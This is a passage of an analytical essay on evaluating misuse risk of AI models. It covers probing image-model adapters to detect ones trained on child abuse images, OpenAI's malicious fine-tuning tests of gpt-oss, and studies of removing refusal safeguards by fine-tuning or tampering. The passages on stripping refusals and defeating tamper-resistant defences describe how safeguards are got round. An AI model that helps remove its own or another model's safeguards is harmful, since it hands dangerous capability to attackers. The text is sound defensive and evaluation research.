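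The Act's rule on hosting matters most to hubs. A provider that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know the file was an abuse image generator when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes it after finding out. The Act does not specify whether an automated flag counts as knowing. Screening uploads may therefore give a hub duties that it could otherwise avoid, at least until someone else alerted it. If most flags are wrong, treating each one as knowledge would also force the hub to delete many harmless files.

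Training a detector requires examples of abuse adapters, and possessing them would fall under the new offence. The Act provides a defence for acts done to prevent or detect crime, and according to the factsheet, the testing regulations could permit relevant organizations to possess such models. Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the adapters with organizations that already had authority to hold them.

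### How Gaussian probing works

Stable Diffusion and Flux are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, usually guided by a text prompt, until a decoder can turn the result into a picture. At every step, each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. Suriyakumar and colleagues' method, Gaussian probing, reads these activations:

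1. The auditor loads the base model with the adapter, and draws m sets of random noise from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). There is no prompt.
2. The adapted model runs each set through T denoising steps.
3. At every step, the program records the activations of a few chosen layers.
4. The program averages the activations over all steps and all sets of noise. This leaves one list of numbers per adapter, and the list has the same length whatever the adapter's rank.
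5. A linear classifier, trained on labelled adapters, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

If H_t(ν) stands for the activations at step t when the model starts from noise ν, the average in its simplest form is

Φ = (1/mT) × the sum of H_t(ν_j) over all steps t and all noise sets ν_j

The program never runs the decoder, so nobody sees or stores a picture.

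The method depends on the activations reflecting what the adapter was trained to draw. For a small change Δ to the weights, the activations change by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J describes how much each activation responds to each weight. Multiplying by J scales each weight change by its effect on the activations, so a small change to influential weights can show up more clearly than a large change to weights that hardly affect the calculation. A classifier that reads the adapter's weights directly lacks this scaling, so it may learn to recognize how someone trained the adapter instead of what they trained it on.

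Some adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 change only the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt, and probes of the image-generating part alone missed them entirely. Adding probes of the text encoder raised the detection rate for adult-content adapters by 28 percentage points.

Other researchers have proposed adjusting the noise to make a classifier more accurate. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because the adjusted noise might lead the model to generate CSAM, and adjusting it might count as intent to do so. *What Lurks Within?*, an earlier method that also avoids generating images, requires a few sample images of whatever the auditor is looking for, so it can't be used here.

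Random probes may still raise legal questions, because they run the same denoising steps that normally produce a picture and omit only the decoding. The UK Act's section on deleting intimate images, for example, defines a photograph to include data that can be converted into one. Before screening uploads this way, a hub would need lawyers in each country to determine whether undecoded output could fall under a similar definition in the law on child abuse images.

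With 512 sets of noise and 30 steps, the model runs 15,360 times for each adapter, which takes about as much computing as generating 512 ordinary images. Screening 100,000 adapters would take as much computing as generating 51 million images. With four sets of noise, the number the researchers used for Flux in their field test, it would take as much as generating 400,000.

### The controlled study

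Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on legal material. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images, such as photographs and paintings, and 1,000 on adult pornography, from which they had removed any suspected CSAM using Thorn's software. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, which range from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers chose each adapter's rank, learning rate, number of training steps and number of images at random, so that the method could not use these settings to tell the two groups apart.

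For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on a compressed version of the adapters' raw weights. Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adapters came from the same image collections as the training adapters. The researchers regard this accuracy as an upper limit and expect it to be lower on a real hub.

A harder test used adapters made from one collection of ordinary images and one of pornography, both left out of training. Both methods still did well. Probing did better on SDXL, but raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux.

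Suriyakumar and colleagues nevertheless prefer probing. They trained classifiers to tell apart adapters from two collections, including pairs in which both collections were ordinary or both were pornographic. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, classifiers using raw weights could distinguish two collections of the same type. Those using probing did little better than chance at this, but they separated ordinary from pornographic collections well. The researchers conclude that the raw-weight classifier relies partly on quirks of particular collections. This doesn't fully explain why it did better on collections it had never seen, since learning the quirks of its training collections would help only if the new collections shared them. The test with rescaled weights addresses this question more directly.

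### Rescaled weights

For this test, the researchers downloaded more than 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, about half of them made for adult content. The makers of the adult adapters had typically used twice the rank and learning rate as the makers of the others, which tends to produce larger changes to the weights. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as the one given the compressed weights, so the second classifier may have been detecting mostly size.

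The researchers measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen adapter from the target class higher than a randomly chosen one from the other class. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.92 means the classifier ranks 92 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

They trained both classifiers on unmodified adapters and then tested them on adapters whose changes they had rescaled to the same size in every layer. The raw-weight classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the probing classifier's rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

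The result supports probing, with two reservations. The raw-weight classifier's score after rescaling has a confidence interval of ±0.095, so the true score could be anywhere from 0.737 to 0.927, and the upper end would mean that rescaling caused no loss. Rescaling also changes how strongly an adapter acts in each layer, because the model adds the adapter's correction to its own weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the rescaled adapters as functionally unchanged, but report no images or other test to confirm it. Such a check would have been legal, since these adapters contained only adult content.

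### The field test

The final test used adapters specialized for CSAM and held by authorized organizations. The comparison group was about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai. A classifier that had not been trained on the adapter being tested had to label it as ordinary, adult or abuse.

| Base model | Abuse adapters | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Ordinary adapters wrongly labelled as abuse |
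|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8% | under 1% |
| Flux | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.2% |

Probing missed none of the abuse adapters. The raw-weight classifier did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 for separating abuse adapters from the others. This was because it had few abuse examples to learn from and thousands of numbers per adapter.

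A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A detector that misses 15% of abuse adapters (q = 15%) would still catch all 18 in a sample (n = 18) with probability 0.85¹⁸, or about 5%. The fourth column of the table gives the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5% for each sample.

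Even these limits assume that the cases are independent and typical of what a hub would encounter. If one person made several of the 18 adapters from similar images, the classifier may have been trained on some and tested on near-copies of them. The paper withholds the adapters' names, where they came from and how they were verified, so that it doesn't help anyone find them. This is sensible, but outsiders therefore cannot check for such overlap.

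The task could also have been easier if the abuse adapters came from different sources than the comparison adapters, which all came from Civitai. People elsewhere may use different training software or start from different modified versions of the base model, and the classifier could have learned to recognize those differences. Probing is less sensitive than using raw weights to the size of an adapter's changes, but it would still detect a different starting model. The organizations that hold the adapters could test for this by adding harmless adapters from the same sources, or by testing the classifier only on adapters from makers whose work was not in its training data.

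The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The method labelled 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as abuse, depending on the base model. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of these labels may be right, because an adapter listed as adult could have had abuse images in its training data. They count the ordinary adapters labelled as abuse as errors. The error rate was highest for Flux. They used only four sets of noise there because of limits on computing and security, but Flux also differs from the other base models, so the cause is unclear.

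### False alarms on a large hub

AUROC and miss rates do not depend on how common abuse adapters are, but the reliability of a flag does. Suppose that users upload 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are specialized for CSAM. A detector that finds all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces

- 100 correct flags
- 99,900 × 1% = 999 false flags

Of the 1,099 flags, 91% are wrong. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

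ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of uploads that are harmful, s is the share of harmful uploads the detector finds, and f is the false-alarm rate. A better s hardly helps, because the detector in the example already finds everything. To make half the flags correct, f would have to fall to about 0.1%, the same as the share of harmful uploads. At the 4.2% measured for ordinary Flux adapters, nearly 98% of flags would be wrong.

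Nobody knows the real share of abuse adapters on any hub, so the 100 in this example is only an illustration, and it is probably too high for a mainstream site that bans them. The field test was also too small to show that a detector meets the 0.1% target. Even with no false alarms, an evaluator would need to test about 3,000 harmless adapters to rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

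The detector would still help decide which files to examine first. In the example, it reduces 100,000 files to 1,099 without missing any harmful ones, so a reviewer would find one abuse adapter in 11 files instead of one in 1,000. Reviewers can't generate images either, but they can look at the description, the example pictures, the uploader's other files and any training captions stored in the adapter. They can send the hardest cases to an organization with the authority to investigate.

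A hub's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much harm it would do if the flag were wrong. Delaying publication for a day while someone checks the file would inconvenience 999 innocent uploaders. Reporting them all to the police would be far worse, and would add 999 false reports to statistics that are already hard to interpret.

### Combined adapters, evasion and new models

Gaussian probing estimates whether someone trained an adapter directly on abuse images, which is a narrower question than whether a user could make such images with it. Suriyakumar and colleagues' claim does not cover combinations of adapters, merged models or longer chains of modifications. A combination can do things that none of its parts was trained to do, and there are far too many combinations for a hub to test. They also cite evidence that removing abuse images from a base model's training data is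 not fully effective, because models can combine concepts that they learned separately. Finding every adapter trained on abuse images would therefore not remove the ability to make them.

Offenders may also try to evade detection once hubs start screening. Rescaling is the only deliberate manipulation the researchers tested, and they call for work on others. Some organizations may start using the method with Thorn's help, so the researchers ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it to them privately and publish only after existing users have a fix. This makes evasion harder, but it also means a hub has to trust the developers about how well the detector resists manipulation.

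The method can't replace testing a new base model before release, because each base model in the study needed its own classifier, trained on abuse adapters for that model. Those adapters become available only after offenders have made them and investigators have found them. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could assess a base model on its own.

Even when the classifier correctly identifies an adapter, it doesn't measure how much capability the adapter adds or show whether the adapter works well. Measuring the added capability would require comparing the model's outputs with and without the adapter, which only a legally authorized tester could do. If the UK government makes its testing regulations, an approved organization could examine a model before release and again after fine-tuning, and give the developer the results without the images.

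## OpenAI's fine-tuning tests before the release of gpt-oss

Testing a language model on biology or hacking is usually legal, so a developer can fine-tune the model for these skills before release and measure how much they improve. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that it released in August 2025 together with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The most dangerous versions they could make were less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for serious risk. In biology, these versions were at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. The results are good evidence of how capable one expert team could make gpt-oss in mid-2025, but weaker evidence of how capable anyone could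 eventually make it.

### The assumed attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. The researchers also used resources that no outsider has, including OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and unpublished biology datasets.

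OpenAI tested fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. It left out the third area, AI self-improvement, because it thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would not change this.

OpenAI used two kinds of training. One cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests to nearly 0% and preserved its scores on general benchmarks. The other used reinforcement learning to try to maximize the model's skill.

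For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while working on a problem. The training data included public question sets and material OpenAI developed with specialists. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers used o3 to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard hacking tools and could browse the web, but they blocked sites with solutions.

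### Biology scores before and after training

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about things that laboratory workers know but rarely write down. The long-form questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench has similar questions about 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not online.

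The model scores in the table are percentages from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary that transcribes the paper's charts, so some values may be wrong. The last row gives Wallace and colleagues' expert baselines, which they calculated differently for different tests.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
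|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
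| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The largest gain was 71.5 points on the long-form questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of those points. On tacit knowledge, nearly all the gain came with browsing. Specialized biology training added only 0.3 to 4.6 points on each test. Wallace and colleagues likewise attribute most of the improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals.

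An attacker could therefore get most of the measured gain without a million-dollar budget, by removing the refusals and connecting the model to a search tool. The expensive part of the experiment added the least, which is mildly reassuring about wealthy attackers but also means that ordinary users could come close to OpenAI's worst case.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. With 108 questions, the standard error of a ProtocolQA score can be as large as 4 points, so the rise from 26.5% to 28.2% is not good evidence of improvement. The fine-tuned model and o3 are practically tied on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead, although it is one point behind in the transcribed scores. But o3 has a clear lead on both tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

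SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes three of them as non-public, so the models are unlikely to have trained on the answers. According to Wallace and colleagues, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The R1 comparison used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1.

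In Papernotes' transcription, the lead of 3 to 5 points holds for the three non-public tests. On the fourth test, which covers virology troubleshooting, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 36.4% and the Perplexity product scored 44.8%. The version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed scored 42.2%, so browsing and extra training may have lowered its score on this test. "Below o3" is therefore a fair summary of OpenAI's own tests, while "about equal to o3" fits the outside scores better.

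### Why the cybersecurity training added so little

The cyber-trained model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges it had not seen in training, but the difference was within the margin of error. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that the cyber-trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, where the model had to chain several steps of an attack, every model scored 0% without hints.

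Removing refusals and adding browsing helped most in biology but did little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused in the cyber tests, so removing refusals added no capability. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in how the model worked, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or giving up too soon on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on this kind of work, and training on 264 more challenges made little difference.

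Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger internal model, and having gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method raised the score by more than 4 points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues added an exponent, α, to the pass@k formula for independent attempts:

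pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is again the success rate of a single attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. They estimated from their fit that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. If α were 0.5, those would be worth only about 19 independent attempts. Someone looking for flaws in public source code on their own computer could make 367 attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

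These results apply to a narrow range of training. The challenges included many cryptography problems but no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers used simple tools. They acknowledge that the model might have performed better with software that divides an attack among several cooperating agents.

### How the scores supported the release

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological threat. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI reasoned that if gpt-oss remained below o3 after the company's best attempt at malicious fine-tuning, then gpt-oss was below High too. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss was below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

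How reassuring this is depends on how far o3 was from the threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to it. It notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. A large part of the case that o3 was below the threshold therefore rested on ProtocolQA's 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later, gives some independent support because o3 also scored below the experts on it, but the gap was only about 4 points on a test with 52 procedures.

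The tests measured what the models could answer, but the definition of High concerns what novices can do with a model's help. A model may outscore experts on written questions without helping a beginner much in a laboratory. Another may score poorly on obscure procedures but still help with common ones. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for key steps in making a threat.

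OpenAI also argued from marginal risk. In the table, the fully trained gpt-oss scores higher than all three other open models on tacit knowledge, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, but the comparison favours gpt-oss because the other models had neither browsing nor extra training. Without those advantages, and with its refusals removed, gpt-oss scored below DeepSeek R1 on three of the four tests. It outscored all three models only on TroubleshootingBench, where Wallace and colleagues found the difference statistically significant.

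This bias strengthens the argument about marginal risk. If somebody had given DeepSeek R1 the same treatment, it would probably have scored higher, leaving gpt-oss with a smaller lead or none. The bias doesn't strengthen the separate claim that gpt-oss is below High, which depends only on how dangerous gpt-oss itself can become.

Wallace and colleagues wrote in the August 2025 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version instead concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited.

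### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI had METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang review the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as most urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. It asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded with the set of procedures in which o3 had inserted errors. METR also asked OpenAI to report refusals separately from wrong answers.

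OpenAI rejected three of the urgent requests:

- One reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little from the rest.
- Another request was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap.
- The third was to measure how much an open model could help by answering only the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would not reveal much about real misuse.

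The last reply is correct about the tests but doesn't remove the concern. An attacker could use a stronger closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and an open model for the rest. Neither model's score would measure what the two can do together.

METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and the lack of them was its main unresolved complaint. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology before the tests, but it did not share them, its reasons for them or the procedure it had followed. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but they cannot tell what score would have led OpenAI to withhold it.

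In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, which would rule out most studies of novices in a laboratory. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request but says it did not change its conclusions.

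### One strong team against many weaker ones

Eric Wallace called the analysis an estimate of a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But OpenAI's model card describes the cyber scores as likely lower bounds on capability, because better tools or prompting could raise them. Strictly, only the second description is right, because a team that trains a model to a score of 28% has shown only that a score of at least 28% is possible. The result works as an upper bound only if nobody else is likely to do better.

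OpenAI had good reasons to expect that. Few hobbyists have its training methods, its data or a million dollars to spend. The cyber results suggest that amateurs would find those capabilities especially hard to add, because the main obstacle was general competence at long tasks, which even OpenAI found hard to improve with a short specialized training run.

But the laboratory made a handful of attempts in mid-2025, while the public can make thousands over many years. Suppose that a typical community fine-tune makes a model 10 points worse at some dangerous task, and that results vary around this average with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of n attempts will change the score by about

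−10 + 5z

where z is 1.9 for 20 attempts, 3.4 for 2,000 and 5.0 for 2 million. The best of 20 is still slightly worse than the original model. The best of 2,000 is 7 points better, which would beat a laboratory that had gained 4 points on its only try.

In this example, going from 2,000 attempts to 2 million adds another 8 points. A new public dataset that improved every attempt by 8 points would have the same effect. Better data and tools are therefore a more realistic threat to OpenAI's estimate than more attempts, particularly since very few uploaders are trying to make a model better at biology or hacking.

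Small teams outside OpenAI have improved other open models by fine-tuning them. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on just 486 successful attempts at hacking challenges. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 2 of the 40 challenges in the Cybench benchmark to solving 7. Its success rate across all the paper's benchmark tasks rose by about 10 points to 31.9%. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because Qwen3 started from a much lower level at these tasks, and models with more room for improvement tend to gain more. OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss is therefore poor evidence about how much fine-tuning can improve other open models.

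Other people's fine-tunes can also perform much worse than the original model. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two variants of the same Qwen3.5 model, which solved 19.7% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench, another hacking benchmark. One variant solved 23.4%, and the other only 4.8%. Their makers may not have been trying to improve hacking skill, but the spread shows that the original model's score may be a poor predictor of any particular variant's score.

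The most plausible way for an attacker to exceed OpenAI's estimate may be to build on someone else's fine-tune. METR notes that its review left out better-resourced actors, and gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and publishes the weights. A malicious user could then download the improved model and remove any remaining refusals. Companies do publish such work, as Nvidia did with its mathematics fine-tune. Wallace and colleagues recognize that harmless training could also produce dangerous skill, but they assume the attacker starts from gpt-oss as OpenAI released it.

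Wallace and colleagues were also less sure about adding knowledge than about improving reasoning. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To find out whether this mattered, they removed refusals from o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores whose training data had not been cut in the same way. The two models did about equally well in biology, which suggests that an attacker could not gain much quickly by putting ordinary biology texts back. But the models differ in other ways, and the researchers say that restoring the hazardous documents might still help.

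A defender of the release can reply that better data and tools will also improve other open models. An attacker in 2028 will presumably choose the best model available then, which is unlikely to be gpt-oss. If so, OpenAI could have underestimated what gpt-oss will eventually be able to do and still be right that releasing it added little risk. With this reply, the case for the release depends more on how gpt-oss compares with other open models than on how dangerous it is in absolute terms.

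### The rising baseline

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better than R1 without fine-tuning. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that these two models were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Their arrival strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss had not become any safer in those weeks.

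Once gpt-oss was public, it became part of the baseline for the next developer. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

A fixed limit would stop the series wherever a developer set it. OpenAI applied one when it tested whether gpt-oss could reach High, in addition to comparing it with rival models. But a limit can do this reliably only if it doesn't change, and a developer that keeps its criteria private can change them without anyone noticing. METR's complaint about the thresholds is therefore about more than good documentation. One company's limit also does not bind other companies.

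OpenAI's closed models, its reference point in the gpt-oss study, have improved quickly. When it published the gpt-oss results, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, which is newer than o3, as High in biology, and it made the same decision for GPT-5's reasoning model. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the score of OpenAI's best model on one set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. On World-Class Biology, a non-public test in the gpt-oss study, o3 scored about 55% and the fine-tuned gpt-oss about 48%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of 68% for a later OpenAI model, higher than any human expert SecureBio had tested.

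AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the delay was five months. Both delays were shorter than those AISI had measured in 2025. The delay in biology may be different. But if open models keep trailing closed ones by roughly this much, some will pass any threshold that closed models passed a few months earlier, and a developer that considers only marginal risk could then justify releasing another such model.

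The strongest argument for releasing a new model that only matches an existing one is that withholding it would protect nobody, because attackers could use the existing one. This holds if the two are interchangeable. But models with equal scores can still differ in how easy they are to fine-tune, how much they cost to run and how often they hallucinate, and Wallace and colleagues say their scores leave out all three. A smaller model that only equals its rivals on a benchmark can still make the same ability available to many more people. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has fewer than 120 billion and needs much less hardware.

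### Checking the prediction against later variants

Others have since adopted the idea of testing versions of a model that an attacker might create. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, the evaluators assume that attackers will fine-tune on public datasets. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, treats tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider a range of possible variants much wider than the one OpenAI tested, including those made by merging models or editing weights directly.

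OpenAI itself has published fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which it recommends for classifying content against a written policy. They are evidence that gpt-oss can be usefully specialized, but they don't test the prediction about biology or hacking, because their purpose is so different.

Community variants could provide that test. OpenAI or SecureBio could collect fine-tunes of gpt-oss from Hugging Face, give each one the same browsing and terminal tools, and run the unpublished biology tests and the professional hacking challenges. They would not need to run every test on every variant, because Kahana and colleagues' search method discards most candidates after about 30 questions. If a variant clearly beat OpenAI's own fine-tuned version, that would prove the supposed upper bound was too low. If none did, confidence in the estimate should grow, although the sample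 would still exclude privately held variants.

As with the mathematics fine-tunes, the evaluators would have to retest any apparent winner on new questions. Suppose that 500 variants were all exactly as good as OpenAI's biology-trained version, which scored about 26% on TroubleshootingBench, and that each answered one question on each of the 52 procedures. The highest score could reach 44% by chance, above the expert baseline of 36.4%.

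## Measuring the effort needed to unlock or restore a capability

OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker with a million dollars could make gpt-oss, but most of the gain came from cheap changes. A developer therefore also needs to know how much effort each gain takes, which depends on whether the model already has the knowledge. Unlocking knowledge behind a model's refusals takes very little effort at every model size researchers have tested. Restoring knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data takes far more retraining, but the computing still costs less than $100 for the models tested so far.

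### The safety gap

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, offers free software for comparing a model with and without its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions. They measured it for five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

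They knew of no test that asks for real weapons instructions and checks the answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore estimated dangerous capability by multiplying two simpler measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons and hacking. The software picks whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would otherwise refuse. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with, as judged by another language model.

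For biology, the accuracy of the Llama models rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removing them did raise compliance, from under 5% in most models to as much as 95%. Meta's safety training had evidently left the knowledge in place and made the models withhold it. With safeguards, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. Without them, larger models scored higher, so the gap between the scores with and without safeguards widened with size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

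If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 95% of requests, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. This comparison probably understates how much the gap grows, because a model can score well on WMDP without knowing much. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. The smallest model beat that rule by 9 points and the largest by 39.

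The formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as harmless exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may overstate the danger if models answer dangerous requests less accurately.

The safety gap measures how much capability a safeguard holds back, but not how hard the safeguard is to remove. Removal was easy here, since one of the two methods used about 50 training examples and the other needed no training. The first method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models, while the second had almost no effect on quality.

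### Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Most developers don't design refusal training to withstand changes to the weights, but researchers have proposed dozens of defences meant to do so. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five models with such defences. They ran each attack with 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result, scoring harm from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer.

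The researchers counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Without this rule, an evaluator can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. When they maximized harmfulness alone, Qwen3 8B complied readily, but its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most resistant of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's general score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

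Whether a defence appears to work depends on how hard the evaluator tries to break it. Researchers usually measure this effort in training steps, where each step updates the weights once after a batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. The defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of this defence and of the other one they tuned. They also cite Casper and colleagues, who observed that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers find that even the best defences withstand only several hundred.

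### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used unfiltered data for one model and removed documents on hazardous biology from the data for the others.

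Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version had a small language model review the flagged documents in the data for the final phase of training and put back those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

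To reduce the effect of guessing, the researchers dropped WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the models assess each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then trained the filtered models on 24,453 specialist documents to teach them what they had missed. Two passes through this collection came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. The experiment stopped there, so it did not establish how much training they could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the added safeguards but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

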